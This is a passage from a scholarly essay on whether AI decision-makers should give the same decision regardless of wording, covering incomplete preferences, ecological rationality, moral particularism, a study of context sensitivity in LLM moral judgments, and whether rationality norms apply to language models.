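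This permission would matter very little if it covered only exact ties, because they are rare. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call indifference a "knife's-edge" relation, because the slightest improvement to either option destroys it. Two cans from the same factory may tie, but two job applicants hardly ever will. (Experimenters can produce ties on purpose, as in the disease problem.)

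The *completeness* axiom of standard decision theory requires that, for any two options, a decision-maker either prefers one or values them exactly equally, so a choice is open only when the options are exactly equal in value. McKenzie and colleagues find this axiom much less compelling than the others. It implies, for example, that there is an exact price at which a person would be indifferent between a hat and the money, though she may only be able to tell that the hat is worth somewhere between $10 and $20 to her. They see no reason why a rational person should be more precise than that.

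Preferences with such gaps are *incomplete*. If two options fall into a gap and no third option beats either, she may choose either one, and she can switch between them when the wording changes without ever choosing an inferior option. Gaps can be wide, unlike ties, so they could excuse much instability.

### Telling a tie from a gap

A numerical example from McKenzie and colleagues applies well to hiring. Suppose a company scores applicants for skill and experience, and its managers agree that a point of skill is worth between two and three points of experience but have never settled on an exact figure. Ana scores 5 for skill and 5 for experience, and Ben scores 4 and 7.5. The table shows their totals before and after Ben's experience score rises to 7.6.

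| Value of a point of skill | Ana | Ben | Ben with slightly more experience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 15 | 15.5 | 15.6 |
| 2.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.6 |
| 3 | 20 | 19.5 | 19.6 |

Ben scores higher if skill is worth 2 and Ana scores higher if it is worth 3, so the company's values don't rank them. The extra experience makes Ben slightly better than he was, but not better than Ana at every weight, so the choice is still open. If the company had valued skill at exactly 2.5, the two would have tied, and the same improvement would have made Ben the better choice.

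The *small-improvement test* distinguishes tied options from unranked ones. Let *a*⁺ be a slightly better version of *a*. If *a* and *b* tie, then *a*⁺ must be better than *b*. So if someone prefers neither *a* nor *b*, and still doesn't prefer *a*⁺ to *b*, the original options were unranked rather than tied.

When the improvement does settle the choice, the test shows less. If Ben's experience had been 7.95, raising it by 0.1 would have put him ahead at every weight between 2 and 3, although he and Ana had been unranked before, because he was already close to being ahead at every weight. Trying the improvement on each applicant in turn helps. In a true tie, any improvement to either applicant settles the choice, but with Ben at 7.95, giving the extra 0.1 to Ana instead would leave it open.

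Another difficulty is that uncertainty can look like a gap. The company may have an exact value for skill, one its managers would agree on if they thought for long enough, but they don't yet know what it is. They would then hesitate over Ana and the improved Ben just as they would if no such value existed. The small-improvement test can't distinguish these two cases, even though one applicant is the better choice if the value exists.

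The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even when one is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the other. She asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, but they weren't equally creative either, since a slightly more creative Michelangelo still wouldn't clearly beat Mozart. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, though, and if that sculptor improved by small steps until he matched Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being *on a par*.

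Critics can answer that some small step moves the sculptor into the gap, just as 0.1 points moved Ben out of it, even if nobody can say which step it is. This disagreement matters less for stability than it might seem, because neither option is better than the other, whether they are on a par or unranked. A decision-maker who takes one today and the other tomorrow therefore hasn't taken a worse option by switching.

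It is hard to find gaps in people's preferences by watching what they choose, because someone who has to take one option will take one whether she prefers it or not. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment designed to avoid this problem. Some participants had to choose and others did not, and they could select several options from the same menu. Tests that make a language model pick one of two options, such as Buchanan and Foster's test with portfolios, have the same problem. An evaluator could add "either" and "cannot rank them" as answers, though a model might have learned to use those phrases to avoid difficult questions.

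Random sampling can also hide the effect of a small improvement. Suppose two options tie for a model, which picks each in half its runs, and slightly improving one raises its choice rate to 52.5%. An evaluator would need about 3,000 runs of each version to distinguish that difference from chance. With 50 runs of each, the evaluator would see no clear effect and might wrongly report a gap.

### When the values themselves conflict

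The managers' values are imprecise, but they point in the same general direction. In other cases, a person accepts two ways of evaluating her options and has no principle for deciding between them. Sher and McKenzie use Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student torn between staying with his mother and leaving to fight the Nazis. His duties as a son (V₁) favour staying (*a*), and his duties as a citizen (V₂) favour leaving (*b*). So *a* ≻₁ *b* but *b* ≻₂ *a*, and he may have no overall ranking.

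Sher and McKenzie reinterpret Bermúdez in the same way. They agree with him that framing effects need not be irrational, but they think incomplete preferences support this conclusion better. A frame can lead someone to evaluate her options in one of two ways, and if her values don't determine which should win, neither choice is a mistake. The eviction may be such a case. "Enforcing the lease" prompts the model to think about the landlord's rights, and "putting a family on the street" prompts it to think about the tenant's needs.

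Conflicting values excuse inconsistency less easily than imprecise preferences do. Someone who picks one can of soup over the next loses nothing, but Sartre's student abandons either his mother or his country. He has good reason to keep thinking, because a better understanding of his duties might show that one outweighs the other. Sher and McKenzie admit that the standard formal models can't help him, because those models start from complete preferences and so assume that he has already reconciled his values. Nobody has a settled theory of which ways of reconciling values are rational.

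Unlike the student, a model working for a company may not have the authority to resolve the conflict itself. If the property company's policy is never to evict families with children in winter, that policy settles the case, even if the two duties seem evenly balanced in general. If the policy doesn't cover the case, the company can still decide what it wants. A model that lets the phrasing determine the answer takes that decision away from the company without anyone noticing.

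McKenzie and colleagues report that participants in recent studies often did not find it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that arguments for and against invariance did little to change their views. This weakens one traditional defence of invariance, which is that people want their choices to satisfy it. The participants could still be wrong, since people can be untroubled by real mistakes.

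### Limits on arbitrary choice

The model may pick only among options that no other option beats. Suppose a third applicant, Cara, scores 4 for skill and 6 for experience. Ana beats her by one point if skill is worth 2 and by two points if it is worth 3, so Ana is better at every weight the company accepts. If the model hires Ana under one wording and Cara under another, the gap in the company's values doesn't justify the difference. Sher and McKenzie therefore call framing effects in one-off choices neutral only if people never choose an option that another definitely outranks.

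An evaluator can turn that condition into a test by gradually improving one option and measuring the effect of wording at each step. If the effect is large between Ana and Ben but disappears between Ana and Cara, the wording may only be settling choices that the company's values leave open. If it persists, the wording is overriding reasons. A similar test would help with the moral rankings in which Grok's verdicts depended on the order of the stories. If disloyalty and physical harm of similar severity are hard to rank, the order might be settling an open question. But if the order still mattered when one story was about a broken promise and the other about a murder, that would be a clear fault.

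Even when a model may pick either option, it isn't justified in claiming that its pick is better. A shopper may take either can, but she has no reason to believe that hers is the better one. Similarly, if neither of two stories describes a worse wrong, a model that calls either one worse is mistaken. This also applies to the two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about religion. Perhaps the applicant was a borderline case and either verdict was acceptable. An honest explanation would then have been that the case was too close to call. Instead, the model called her debts insurmountable in one explanation and said in the other that her good credit outweighed them, which can't both be true.

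Arbitrary choices can also form an unfair pattern, as in the earlier case of a model that decides borderline applications by religion. Suppose two groups of 500 people apply for loans. In each group, 300 are clearly creditworthy, 100 are clearly not and 100 are borderline. A model decides the clear cases correctly, but in borderline cases it approves applicants whose names are common in the first group and rejects those whose names are common in the second. It therefore approves 400 people in the first group (80%) and 300 in the second (60%).

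The second group can complain even though each decision fits the applicant's finances. A borderline applicant's finances don't favour approval over rejection, but there can still be a reason to prefer one policy for deciding many such cases over another. Suppose a lender could decide borderline cases by name or by lot. Both policies approve 100 borderline applicants on average and should earn the same money, but only deciding by name favours one group.

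A language model that handles thousands of applications with the same weights in effect has a policy, even if nobody intended one, whereas a person who picks once may have none. The comparison with the soup cans is therefore misleading for many of the decisions that companies give to models.

The pattern can be unfair even when it doesn't involve religion or ethnicity. If a model always favours surnames that come early in the alphabet, people called Young will repeatedly lose borderline decisions. The harm is greater when several lenders use the same model. If a borderline applicant applies to five lenders that each toss a fair coin, there is about a 3% chance that all five reject her. If all five use a model that decides against her name, they will all reject her.

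Random choice removes the pattern, but it can cause a different problem when one decision builds on another. Suppose a company needs new accounting software and its values don't rank two systems, one cheap and one flexible. On Monday a model orders training for the staff, on Tuesday it buys the licences, and on Wednesday it hires a consultant to install the software. If the model picks a system at random each day, there is a 75% chance that the three purchases won't all be for the same one. The company may end up with staff trained on software it doesn't own. Each pick is acceptable on its own, but a mixed set is worse than buying everything for either system.

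The model's choice rates in this example are stable at 50%, so stability doesn't prevent the loss. Always choosing the first-listed system, though arbitrary, would work better as long as the list stayed in the same order. The company needs the model to have a record of Monday's purchase when it acts on Tuesday.

The same problem affects trading. Sher and McKenzie describe a mug that is worth between $5 and $10 to someone who has no exact price for it. She might buy it for $9, since it could be worth that much to her, and later sell it for $6, since it could also be worth that little. Each trade is permissible, but together they lose her $3. The people she deals with don't need to reword anything, unlike the trader who exploits a model by redescribing contracts.

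In *The Rationality of Choice*, Mandler (2025) argues that people with incomplete preferences can avoid such harm by keeping what they have unless someone offers them something clearly better. Under that rule, she keeps her $9 because the mug isn't clearly worth more. If she starts with the mug, she turns down an offer of $6 for it.

Her choices will look intransitive. She won't swap $6 for the mug or the mug for $9, but she will swap $6 for $9. Someone who read a preference into each choice would conclude that she prefers $6 to the mug, the mug to $9, and $9 to $6. But nobody can use this circle to take her money, because she swaps only when the new option is definitely better. Mandler makes the more general point that an agent can violate completeness and transitivity without making decisions that leave it worse off.

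She could also choose an arbitrary price within the range, such as $7, and stick to it, buying the mug only for less and selling it only for more. Her price would have no better justification than $6 or $8, but she would never sell the mug for less than she paid. Researchers have observed something similar in people. Their first valuation of an unfamiliar product can be quite arbitrary, but their later valuations are consistent with it. *Choices without preferences* (2025), by Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, develops a theory of rational choice for people with incomplete preferences. McKenzie and colleagues write that the theory requires some choices to depend on earlier ones, and that it helps explain both this pattern and people's tendency to stay with what they have.

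The record of an earlier choice can be relevant context even if that choice was arbitrary. On Monday, nothing favoured either accounting system. By Tuesday, the company has paid to train its staff on one of them, so the model should buy the licences for that one. If an evaluator ran Tuesday's request with and without the record of Monday's order, a difference between the two decisions would be a sign that the model was using the record properly.

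## Fit to the situation as a rival standard

A doctor who is blunt with colleagues and gentle with patients is responding sensibly to who she is talking to. Some critics of stability generalise from cases like hers. They hold that good decision-makers suit their conduct to the setting and shouldn't aim to behave the same way in every setting. Versions of this view exist in psychology, in a recent theory of social norms and in moral philosophy.

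### Success in an environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge a way of deciding by how well it works in the environment where people use it. They call this standard *ecological rationality*. On this view, breaking an axiom isn't a mistake unless it does harm in that environment.

One of their examples is the recognition heuristic. Someone asked which of two cities has more people picks the one she has heard of, if she has heard of only one. Suppose there are 100 cities and she has heard of 50 (the numbers are invented). Of the 4,950 possible pairs, 2,500 contain exactly one city she has heard of, and the rule gets 80% of those right. In 1,225 pairs she has heard of both cities and relies on what else she knows, which gets 60% right. In the other 1,225 she has heard of neither and guesses. Overall she is right 68% of the time. A friend who has heard of all 100 cities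 can never use the rule, and if his other knowledge is no better than hers, he is right only 60% of the time.

The rule works because large cities tend to be in the news, even though fame doesn't make a city large. It would work badly for towns that were in the news because of floods. So a feature that is a good guide in one environment can be worthless in another.

By this standard, a lender should ask whether a model makes good loans to the people who actually apply, rather than whether an irrelevant sentence can change its decisions. This could excuse some instability. If the sentence that misled Jev about climate ethics almost never turns up by accident, Jev's weakness does its users little harm. But once applicants learn that mentioning a picnic helps, more of them will mention one, and the model's past success will be a poor predictor of how well it does in the future.

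Ecological rationality does not support sensitivity to irrelevant text as such. If favourite colours are unrelated to repayment among a bank's applicants, a rule that uses them can't do better than the best rule that ignores them. At most, the sensitivity could be a tolerable side effect of an otherwise quick and accurate rule.

### Standards that belong to communities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, go further and treat the standards of rationality themselves as social norms. They model a person as something like a language model, which continues a pattern given its memories and what it observes. The classical rational actor asks what her options are, what would follow from each, and which has the highest expected value. Leibo and colleagues are more interested in someone who asks what kind of situation this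 is, what kind of person she is, and what such a person does in such a situation. (They don't claim that people literally ask themselves these questions.)

In this theory, a behavior is a norm if a community's customary approval and disapproval encourage it. Norms depend heavily on context. For example, a joke that is fine to make about one's own family may be offensive when made about a friend's. Leibo and colleagues think standards of reasoning vary in the same way, which would explain why some academic disciplines prefer logical argument and others prefer narrative. Even people's use of basic logic seems to depend on the setting. From "if it rained, the ground is wet" and "the ground is dry", it follows that it didn't rain. People often fail to make such inferences in abstract laboratory puzzles, but they make them readily during an argument.

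Some sensitivity to context looks normal under the theory. A person is convention-sensitive, as the theory defines it, if replacing the precedents in her memory makes her more likely to follow the new ones. That description is a good fit for the model that began approving refunds for a computer game after researchers changed three past denials to approvals.

However, this theory describes how people behave and what communities call rational, and it doesn't follow that the communities are right. If all the lenders in a town turned away a religious minority and frowned on any lender who didn't, rejecting those applicants would be a norm there but still unjust.

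The verdict also depends on whose patterns set the standard. According to Leibo and colleagues, people deem a thought or action rational if it is a probable continuation, given the relevant observations and the prevailing standards of reasoning. If the probabilities were the model's own, a model that rejected applicants who liked green could count as rational just because it did so reliably. By the community's probabilities, the model is at fault, because loan officers don't decide that way. On this second reading the theory supports stability in lending, since a loan application is the same kind of situation whether or not the applicant mentions green, and banks generally have norms against deciding by favourite colour.

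### Reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends *moral particularism*, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. His main argument is that a feature can count for an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library. The same happens outside ethics. If something looks red to me, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue.

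Dancy also points out that a fact can matter without being a reason for or against anything. If somebody threatened me into making a promise, the promise may give me no reason to keep it, yet the absence of a threat isn't itself a reason to keep a promise. An evaluator who asks only whether a sentence counts for or against an option could therefore wrongly dismiss a sentence that affects how much other facts count.

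If Dancy is right, nobody can draw up a list of irrelevant features in advance. Haas and colleagues' test of moral competence treats the day of the week as irrelevant to whether someone may lie to his spouse. The day usually is irrelevant, but not if the couple have promised each other complete honesty on Sundays. Similarly, religion is irrelevant to whether someone should get a loan but relevant to which meals a hospital should serve him. So an experimenter who adds the same sentence to 1,000 cases and counts every changed decision as a fault assumes the sentence is irrelevant in all of them.

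One reply is that longer principles can handle such cases, for example "return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it". Dancy thinks the exceptions will never run out. The case for stability doesn't depend on who is right. If a sentence neither counts for or against any option in a particular case nor affects how anything else counts, a particularist should agree that it leaves the right decision unchanged. But he denies that anyone can know this without looking at the case. Someone therefore has to check each case, which slows testing but leaves the argument from reasons intact.

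### An experiment on moral context

Most tests of stability add text that the experimenters consider irrelevant. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) instead adds details that tend to change people's moral judgments. The study started with an existing set of 680 dilemmas, each about a rule such as "do not kill" or "do not deceive", and kept those in which exactly one of the two actions breaks the rule. GPT-4o then wrote up to three variations of each dilemma, and a manual review removed the unnatural ones. The resulting dataset, *Contextual MoralChoice*, has 302 base dilemmas with 269 consequentialist, 138 emotional and 178 relational variations.

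In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The table shows how each variation changes the story, along with the average rise in the rate of choosing to break the rule across the dilemmas, in percentage points. (The models' averages cover the 108 dilemmas that have all three variations, and the people's averages cover 20.)

| Variation | Change to the hostage story | Models | People |
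| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 10.4 | 8.3 |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas for help | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| Relational | The hostages are "your family" | 5.3 | 12.2 |

Sauter and Schirmer gave every version to 22 models 60 times each, using three question formats and both orders of the two actions. Sampling variation and the order of the options are therefore unlikely to explain the averages. In the base dilemmas, 19 of the models usually kept to the rule. Nearly all shifted towards breaking it when the context changed, and most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 points. GPT-5.1 moved by only 4 to 5 points, and letting it reason first altered those figures by less than 2 points. (All the models date from 2025 or earlier.)

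The experiment had no control with irrelevant additions of the same length, so some of the shift in answers may be unrelated to their content. Confusion is unlikely to explain all of it, though. Confusion should push answers towards 50%, which would move the most rule-abiding models furthest, but the shifts were about the same size whether a model mostly kept to the rules or was nearly evenly divided.

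### Reasons or emphasis

Whether these shifts are faults depends on what each variation added. The consequentialist version of the hostage story adds a reason. Sauter and Schirmer meant to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule without changing the outcomes, but the base version never mentions further crimes. Preventing them is an extra benefit, and a decision-maker who gave it no weight would be ignoring something important. (Whether it is enough to justify a killing is another matter.)

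The emotional version mostly adds emphasis, since kidnapped people are presumably terrified whether or not anyone records them. In other dilemmas, an emotional detail could be evidence of how badly someone is suffering. In one, the model must decide whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform. After the researchers added a mention of sleepless nights and anxiety, some GPT-4 and Claude models went from giving one answer every time to giving the other every time. The detail was relevant if the base version left it unclear whether anyone was suffering, but that seems like a large shift for one detail to cause.

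The relational version changes a fact, and people disagree about whether that fact is a reason. Many think parents should do more for their own child than for a stranger's, while impartial moral theories give both children equal weight. The decision-maker's role matters as well. A father may have special duties to his kidnapped family, but a police commander in the same position should probably hand the case to someone else. A language model has no family, so it has to answer as the person in the story or as an adviser to that person, and the answer might reasonably differ. (Insensitivity can be a fault too, and some models ignore who bears the consequences even when this clearly matters.)

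So a model that responded well to reasons would probably shift in many of the consequentialist cases and in few of the emotional ones. The models' averages fit that pattern better than people's do. But the survey can't establish that people are most sensitive to family ties, because the margins of error for the three kinds of variation overlap heavily.

### People as a benchmark

Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people, who each saw one version of each of the 20 dilemmas. They told participants to follow their gut feeling, which may have increased the effect of screams and family ties and reduced the effect of consequences. About 71% of participants were under 35, and 86% had a European cultural background. But a larger and more varied sample wouldn't make human sensitivity the right target, because its answers would still reflect people's biases. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating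 human judgment as ideal, and mention that people tend to favour their own group.

Some differences between models and people are hard to score for this reason. When a dilemma contained an explicit command, such as a military order to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variations changed people's answers a lot and hardly changed the models'. Someone who wants models to resemble people would call this a failure, but it might reassure someone who wants them to follow orders from an authorised source.

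The researchers also checked whether models that agreed with people about the base dilemmas responded to context on the same dilemmas as people did. For each model, they ranked the 20 dilemmas by how far a variation shifted its choices and compared this with the ranking for people. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the base dilemmas, but its correlations were 0.52 for the consequentialist variations and 0.61 for the emotional ones. GPT-5.1 agreed with people more often, on 45%, but all three of its correlations were close to zero. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model that agrees with people on the base dilemmas doesn't necessarily shift as they do.

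That is true of individual models, but agreement on the base case is still some guide. Across the 22 models, base agreement has a correlation of about 0.6 with the average of each model's three correlations. The survey was also small for this purpose, with only about 33 respondents for each version of a dilemma. Chance alone would typically move the difference between two versions by about 12 points, which is as large as the average shifts being measured. Because of this noise, even a model that responded to context exactly as people do would have fallen well short of a correlation of 1.

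### The same standard applied to different facts

Defenders of stability can accept nearly everything in the critics' examples, because a decision-maker who applies the same standard to different facts will make different decisions. The gentle doctor, for example, may always speak in the way that helps her listener most, and what helps a patient differs from what helps a colleague.

Sauter and Schirmer mention someone who wouldn't smuggle an illegal medicine for a stranger but might do so for her own child. Suppose she breaks the law whenever the benefit times the weight she gives the recipient is above 10. The medicine's benefit is 6 for any patient, and she gives strangers a weight of 1 and her child a weight of 3. The same standard then gives 6 for a stranger and 18 for her child, so she smuggles the medicine only for her child. Changing the patient's name or the colour of the pills wouldn't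 change her decision, so she is stable. Someone who gave everyone a weight of 1 would also be stable, and would refuse both times.

This also answers Sauter and Schirmer's worry that models that hold rigidly to a standard may overlook morally important context, such as whether an act is routine or urgent. A stable model can still respond to urgency, since urgency can change how much is at stake.

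However, the reply would also defend decisions that depend on irrelevant facts, because "approve applicants unless they like green" is a fixed standard too. As with Maurice's preferences, someone has to say which facts may count.

### Letting context change the weights

A bolder critic might say that the standard itself should change with the context. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, propose something like this for machines that must act when people disagree about ethics. The machine gives each moral theory a weight, such as the share of people who accept it, and scores each option by a weighted average:

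S(*a*) = Σₜ *w*ₐ(*t*) × *t*(*a*)

Here *t*(*a*) is the score that theory *t* gives to option *a*, and *w*ₐ(*t*) is the weight of that theory when the machine scores *a*. The weights can differ between options because a theory may be more reliable about one than another. For example, a machine with little computing power has reason to give less weight to a theory that depends on complicated predictions.

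In their example, a small firefighting robot is in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin in the left room, which many diabetics may need, or an unconscious patient in the right room. Under one theory, act utilitarianism, the robot judges each act by its consequences. Under the other, two-level utilitarianism, it follows rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it doesn't. It has a rule about saving lives that covers the patient, but no rule about insulin.

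| | Left room (insulin) | Right room (patient) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level score | 4 | 3 |
| Initial weights (act, two-level) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| Reliability (act, two-level) | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 1 |
| Adjusted weights (act, two-level) | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.13, 0.87 |
| Overall score | 2.2 | 2.61 |

The robot multiplies each initial weight by the theory's reliability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the left room, it gets 0.06 and 0.04, which rescale to the initial weights of 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, it gets 0.06 and 0.40, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. The left room therefore scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4, or 2.2, and the right room scores 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61. The robot goes to the right room, although the left room scores higher under each theory.

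This violates the *weak Pareto principle*, which requires the overall ranking to put one option above another if every theory does. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods for adjusting and combining weights can violate it. They don't regard this as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the total. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men department by department but a lower rate overall, because a larger share of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

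The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't show that the robot chose well. The result depends on giving the two rooms different weights. If both rooms had the same weights, the left room would win by one point whatever the weights were, because each theory prefers it by one point. Context could therefore change the weights without causing this problem, as long as the same weights applied to both rooms.

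The result also depends on where zero falls on each theory's scale. If the left and right rooms scored 1 and 0 under two-level utilitarianism instead of 4 and 3, the left room would still lead by one point, but the overall scores would be 1 and 0 and the robot would go left. Unless zero has a definite meaning, such as an act that is neither good nor bad, the robot's choice depends on an arbitrary feature of the scale.

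A defender of fixed standards would instead account for the robot's poor predictions within each theory. If the robot can't tell how long the blockade will last, it should include that uncertainty when it estimates the insulin's value under each theory. Both theories might then favor saving the patient, and the robot could save him without overruling them.

### Who settles relevance

Defenders and critics can agree that decisions should respond to relevant differences and ignore the rest. They still disagree about how to decide which differences are relevant. Ecological rationality judges relevance by results, but someone must first define a good result. A bank that counted only repaid loans might use an applicant's religion if it happened to predict default. If relevance depends on the community's norms, a model that serves several communities needs a way to choose between their norms. Particularists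 trust good judgment about the individual case, which is hard for others to check.

When a company deploys a model, its aims settle many cases, within the limits of law and fairness. A charity that makes emergency loans may want its model to respond to an applicant's distress, while a commercial lender may want the same words to make no difference. A changed decision between the two settings wouldn't then be a failure of stability. (Whether a model's own preferences vary between such settings is a further question.)

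Sauter and Schirmer show that a company could have some control over this. They compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when it read the base dilemmas and the variations. They then added the average difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered. Adding it made the model more sensitive to that kind of context. Subtracting it could remove the average shift, but lowered the model's scores on general tests by 1 to 3 points. They suggest that a legal system might need less sensitivity and a personal assistant more. But the method weakened the model's response to extra benefits as well as to screams, so a company that used it would still have to decide which kinds of context should matter.

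An evaluator faces the same choice, but could at least ask people who know the setting to sort the added sentences into relevant and irrelevant ones before anyone sees how the model responded. If they agreed that a sentence was irrelevant, a changed decision would be good evidence of a fault. If they disagreed, as they probably would about family ties, the evaluator could report the change without calling it an error.

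## Whether norms of rationality apply to a language model

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that a language model can decide well or badly, which isn't true of everything. A river that flows to the left of a rock one year and to the right the next hasn't made inconsistent choices. It is *arational*, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to it. Someone who believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed is *irrational*, because the norms apply to her and she breaks them. If language models are like rivers in this respect, a model that changes its loan decisions because of a sentence about religion may do a lot of harm, but it isn't irrational.

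In *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and the computer scientists Elias Stengel-Eskin, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models. They use "rational" in a demanding sense, which concerns representational states, such as beliefs, and how they fit together. Only something that has such states can be irrational in this sense. They set aside a weaker sense, in which anything is rational if its behavior serves some goal well. A chess program that finds winning moves is rational in the weaker sense, whatever goes on inside it.

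### From predicting text to aiming at truth

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states can represent the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) argues for this by claiming that models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. But a representation isn't necessarily a belief. Daydreams are representations too, and unlike beliefs, they aren't defective when they're false. So a model has beliefs only if truth is the standard for its internal states.

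Hofweber and colleagues think norms of rationality don't apply to a model trained only to predict text, because its internal states serve to predict text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose the training text includes a forum where people insist that the Earth is flat. The model should predict that the next post will insist on it too, and an internal state that helps with this prediction is working properly. This would hold even if most of the training text happened to be true, because the states would still be for prediction.

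They treat coherence in the same way. People should avoid contradictory beliefs because they are trying to represent a world that has no contradictions. A model that has faithfully learned the internet's text will reproduce the many contradictions in it, so a purely predictive model is arational.

Companies usually train their models further, for example by having people rate answers and adjusting the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if this training rewards truthful answers, the states that produce the answers acquire the function of being true. These states can then count as beliefs, and contradictory beliefs are a fault because at least one of them must be false. Training on text selected for its truth, or connecting the model to a camera, could have the same effect. They conclude that coherence norms apply to models trained for truthfulness,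 among which they count models trained on human ratings, but not to models that only predict text.

The step from ratings to truth is open to doubt because, as Hofweber and colleagues admit, a rater can reward only what she believes to be true. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), which criticises OpenAI's explanation of why models make things up, argues that such models learn only which words fit together, and that no reward can make them track truth without independent access to the world. But something can have a function that it performs badly, as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. To defeat the argument about function, a critic would have to show that rewards never make answers truer, not just that they do so unreliably.

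### Measuring how strongly a model believes something

Coherence norms also apply to *credences*, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Language models compute probabilities for words, and it isn't obvious how to get from those to a credence in a whole claim. Hofweber and colleagues propose the *Minimal Assent Connection*. For any claim *p*, take the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways the model might agree, such as "yes" and "sure". Call the total as(*p*), and call the corresponding total for disagreement ds(*p*). The model's credence is

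cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

Suppose a model is asked whether an applicant will repay a loan, and it gives 60% of the probability to answers that she will, 20% to answers that she won't, and 20% to answers such as "I can't predict that". The evasive answers express neither belief nor disbelief, so the calculation excludes them, and the model's credence that she will repay is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

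The definition doesn't guarantee coherence. Hofweber and colleagues intend this, because a norm that nobody could break would be pointless. If the same model has a credence of 0.40 that the applicant *won't* repay, its two credences add up to 1.15 instead of 1. To explain why this is a fault, they use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, in which inaccuracy is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one).

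| Credences that she will and won't repay | Inaccuracy if she repays | Inaccuracy if she doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 and 0.40 | 0.223 | 0.923 |
| 0.675 and 0.325 | 0.211 | 0.911 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth whatever the applicant does. Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth however things turn out. So anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent, whether it is a person or a program.

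### When the number changes with the prompt

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same ratio and reject it. One of their complaints is that it leaves out answers such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the claim. (Hofweber and colleagues exclude expressions of certainty and doubt on purpose. They regard these as the model's comments on its own confidence, and want to be able to ask whether the comments match the credence.)

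Their other objection, which matters more for stability, is that a model can give different probabilities to "yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Any formula that infers a credence from one wording seems to favour that wording arbitrarily. Keeling and Street conclude that it is unclear how to infer credences from these probabilities, and that the evidence that models have credences at all is inconclusive.

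A defender of the Minimal Assent Connection could instead accept both numbers and say that the model has two credences in one claim. Instability under rewording would then be a fault by Joyce's measure, at least for beliefs. If the credences are 0.75 under one wording and 0.55 under the other, replacing both with 0.65 lowers the total inaccuracy whether the claim is true or false.

The account given by Hofweber and colleagues is less useful for judging the effects of added text. The norm for new information is updating by conditional probability, and they deny that this norm applies to present language models. People get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, but Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what would count as evidence for a model. When engineers retrain a model or edit one of its beliefs, the change comes from outside and isn't a rational response. On their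 account, a model can therefore be faulted for giving different credences to two wordings of a claim, but not for raising its estimate of default after reading a sentence about a favourite colour, because the updating norm doesn't yet apply to it.

This seems too lenient. Retraining a model may well be like brain surgery, but giving it a prompt is more like giving a person something to read. When a loan officer learns an applicant's income from a form, the form is evidence for her. If a model is trained to answer truthfully based on the text it is given, that text seems to count as its evidence too.

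Another difficulty is that giving consistent answers may be part of having a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) infers beliefs from behavior alone, and cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's suggestion that a model believes something if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, similarly looks for beliefs that stay the same across related questions, and larger models pass its consistency checks more often. If consistency is a condition of belief, a model whose answer changes with every rewording has no belief about the matter and can't be irrational about it, while a model that is only occasionally inconsistent can be.

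Hofweber and colleagues also see a problem with testing models for irrationality. A chatbot is trained first to imitate text that contains contradictions and then to be truthful, so a contradiction in its answers might show either that it is irrational or that it imitates its training text well. To tell which, they propose training a model from scratch on text whose contradictions they control. In a companion study, such a model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text, but the model fell far short of ideal updating after researchers edited its beliefs.

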